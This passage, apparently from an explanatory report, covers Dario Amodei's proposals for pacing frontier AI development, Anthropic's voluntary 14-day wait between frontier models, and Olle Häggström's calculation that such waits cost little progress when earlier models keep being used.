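Amodei still rejected a pause in his November essay because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build AI safely. He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to the page title of *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

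As a first step towards the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Parekh adds that Amodei proposed that the law set a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought this was far too little. Amodei's September essay had reminded him of a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. He later revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI, so six waits of 14 days would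 add up to 84 days.

Even that is an upper limit, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If a new model makes research k times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/k)

days of progress at the new speed. When a new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait costs only seven days, or 42 days over six generations. A 90-day wait would cost 45 days each time, or 270 days in total. Amodei had hoped in September to gain an extra year or two. With the same doubling, the voluntary wait would take about 52 generations to gain one year, and the longest wait he proposed for the law would take about eight.
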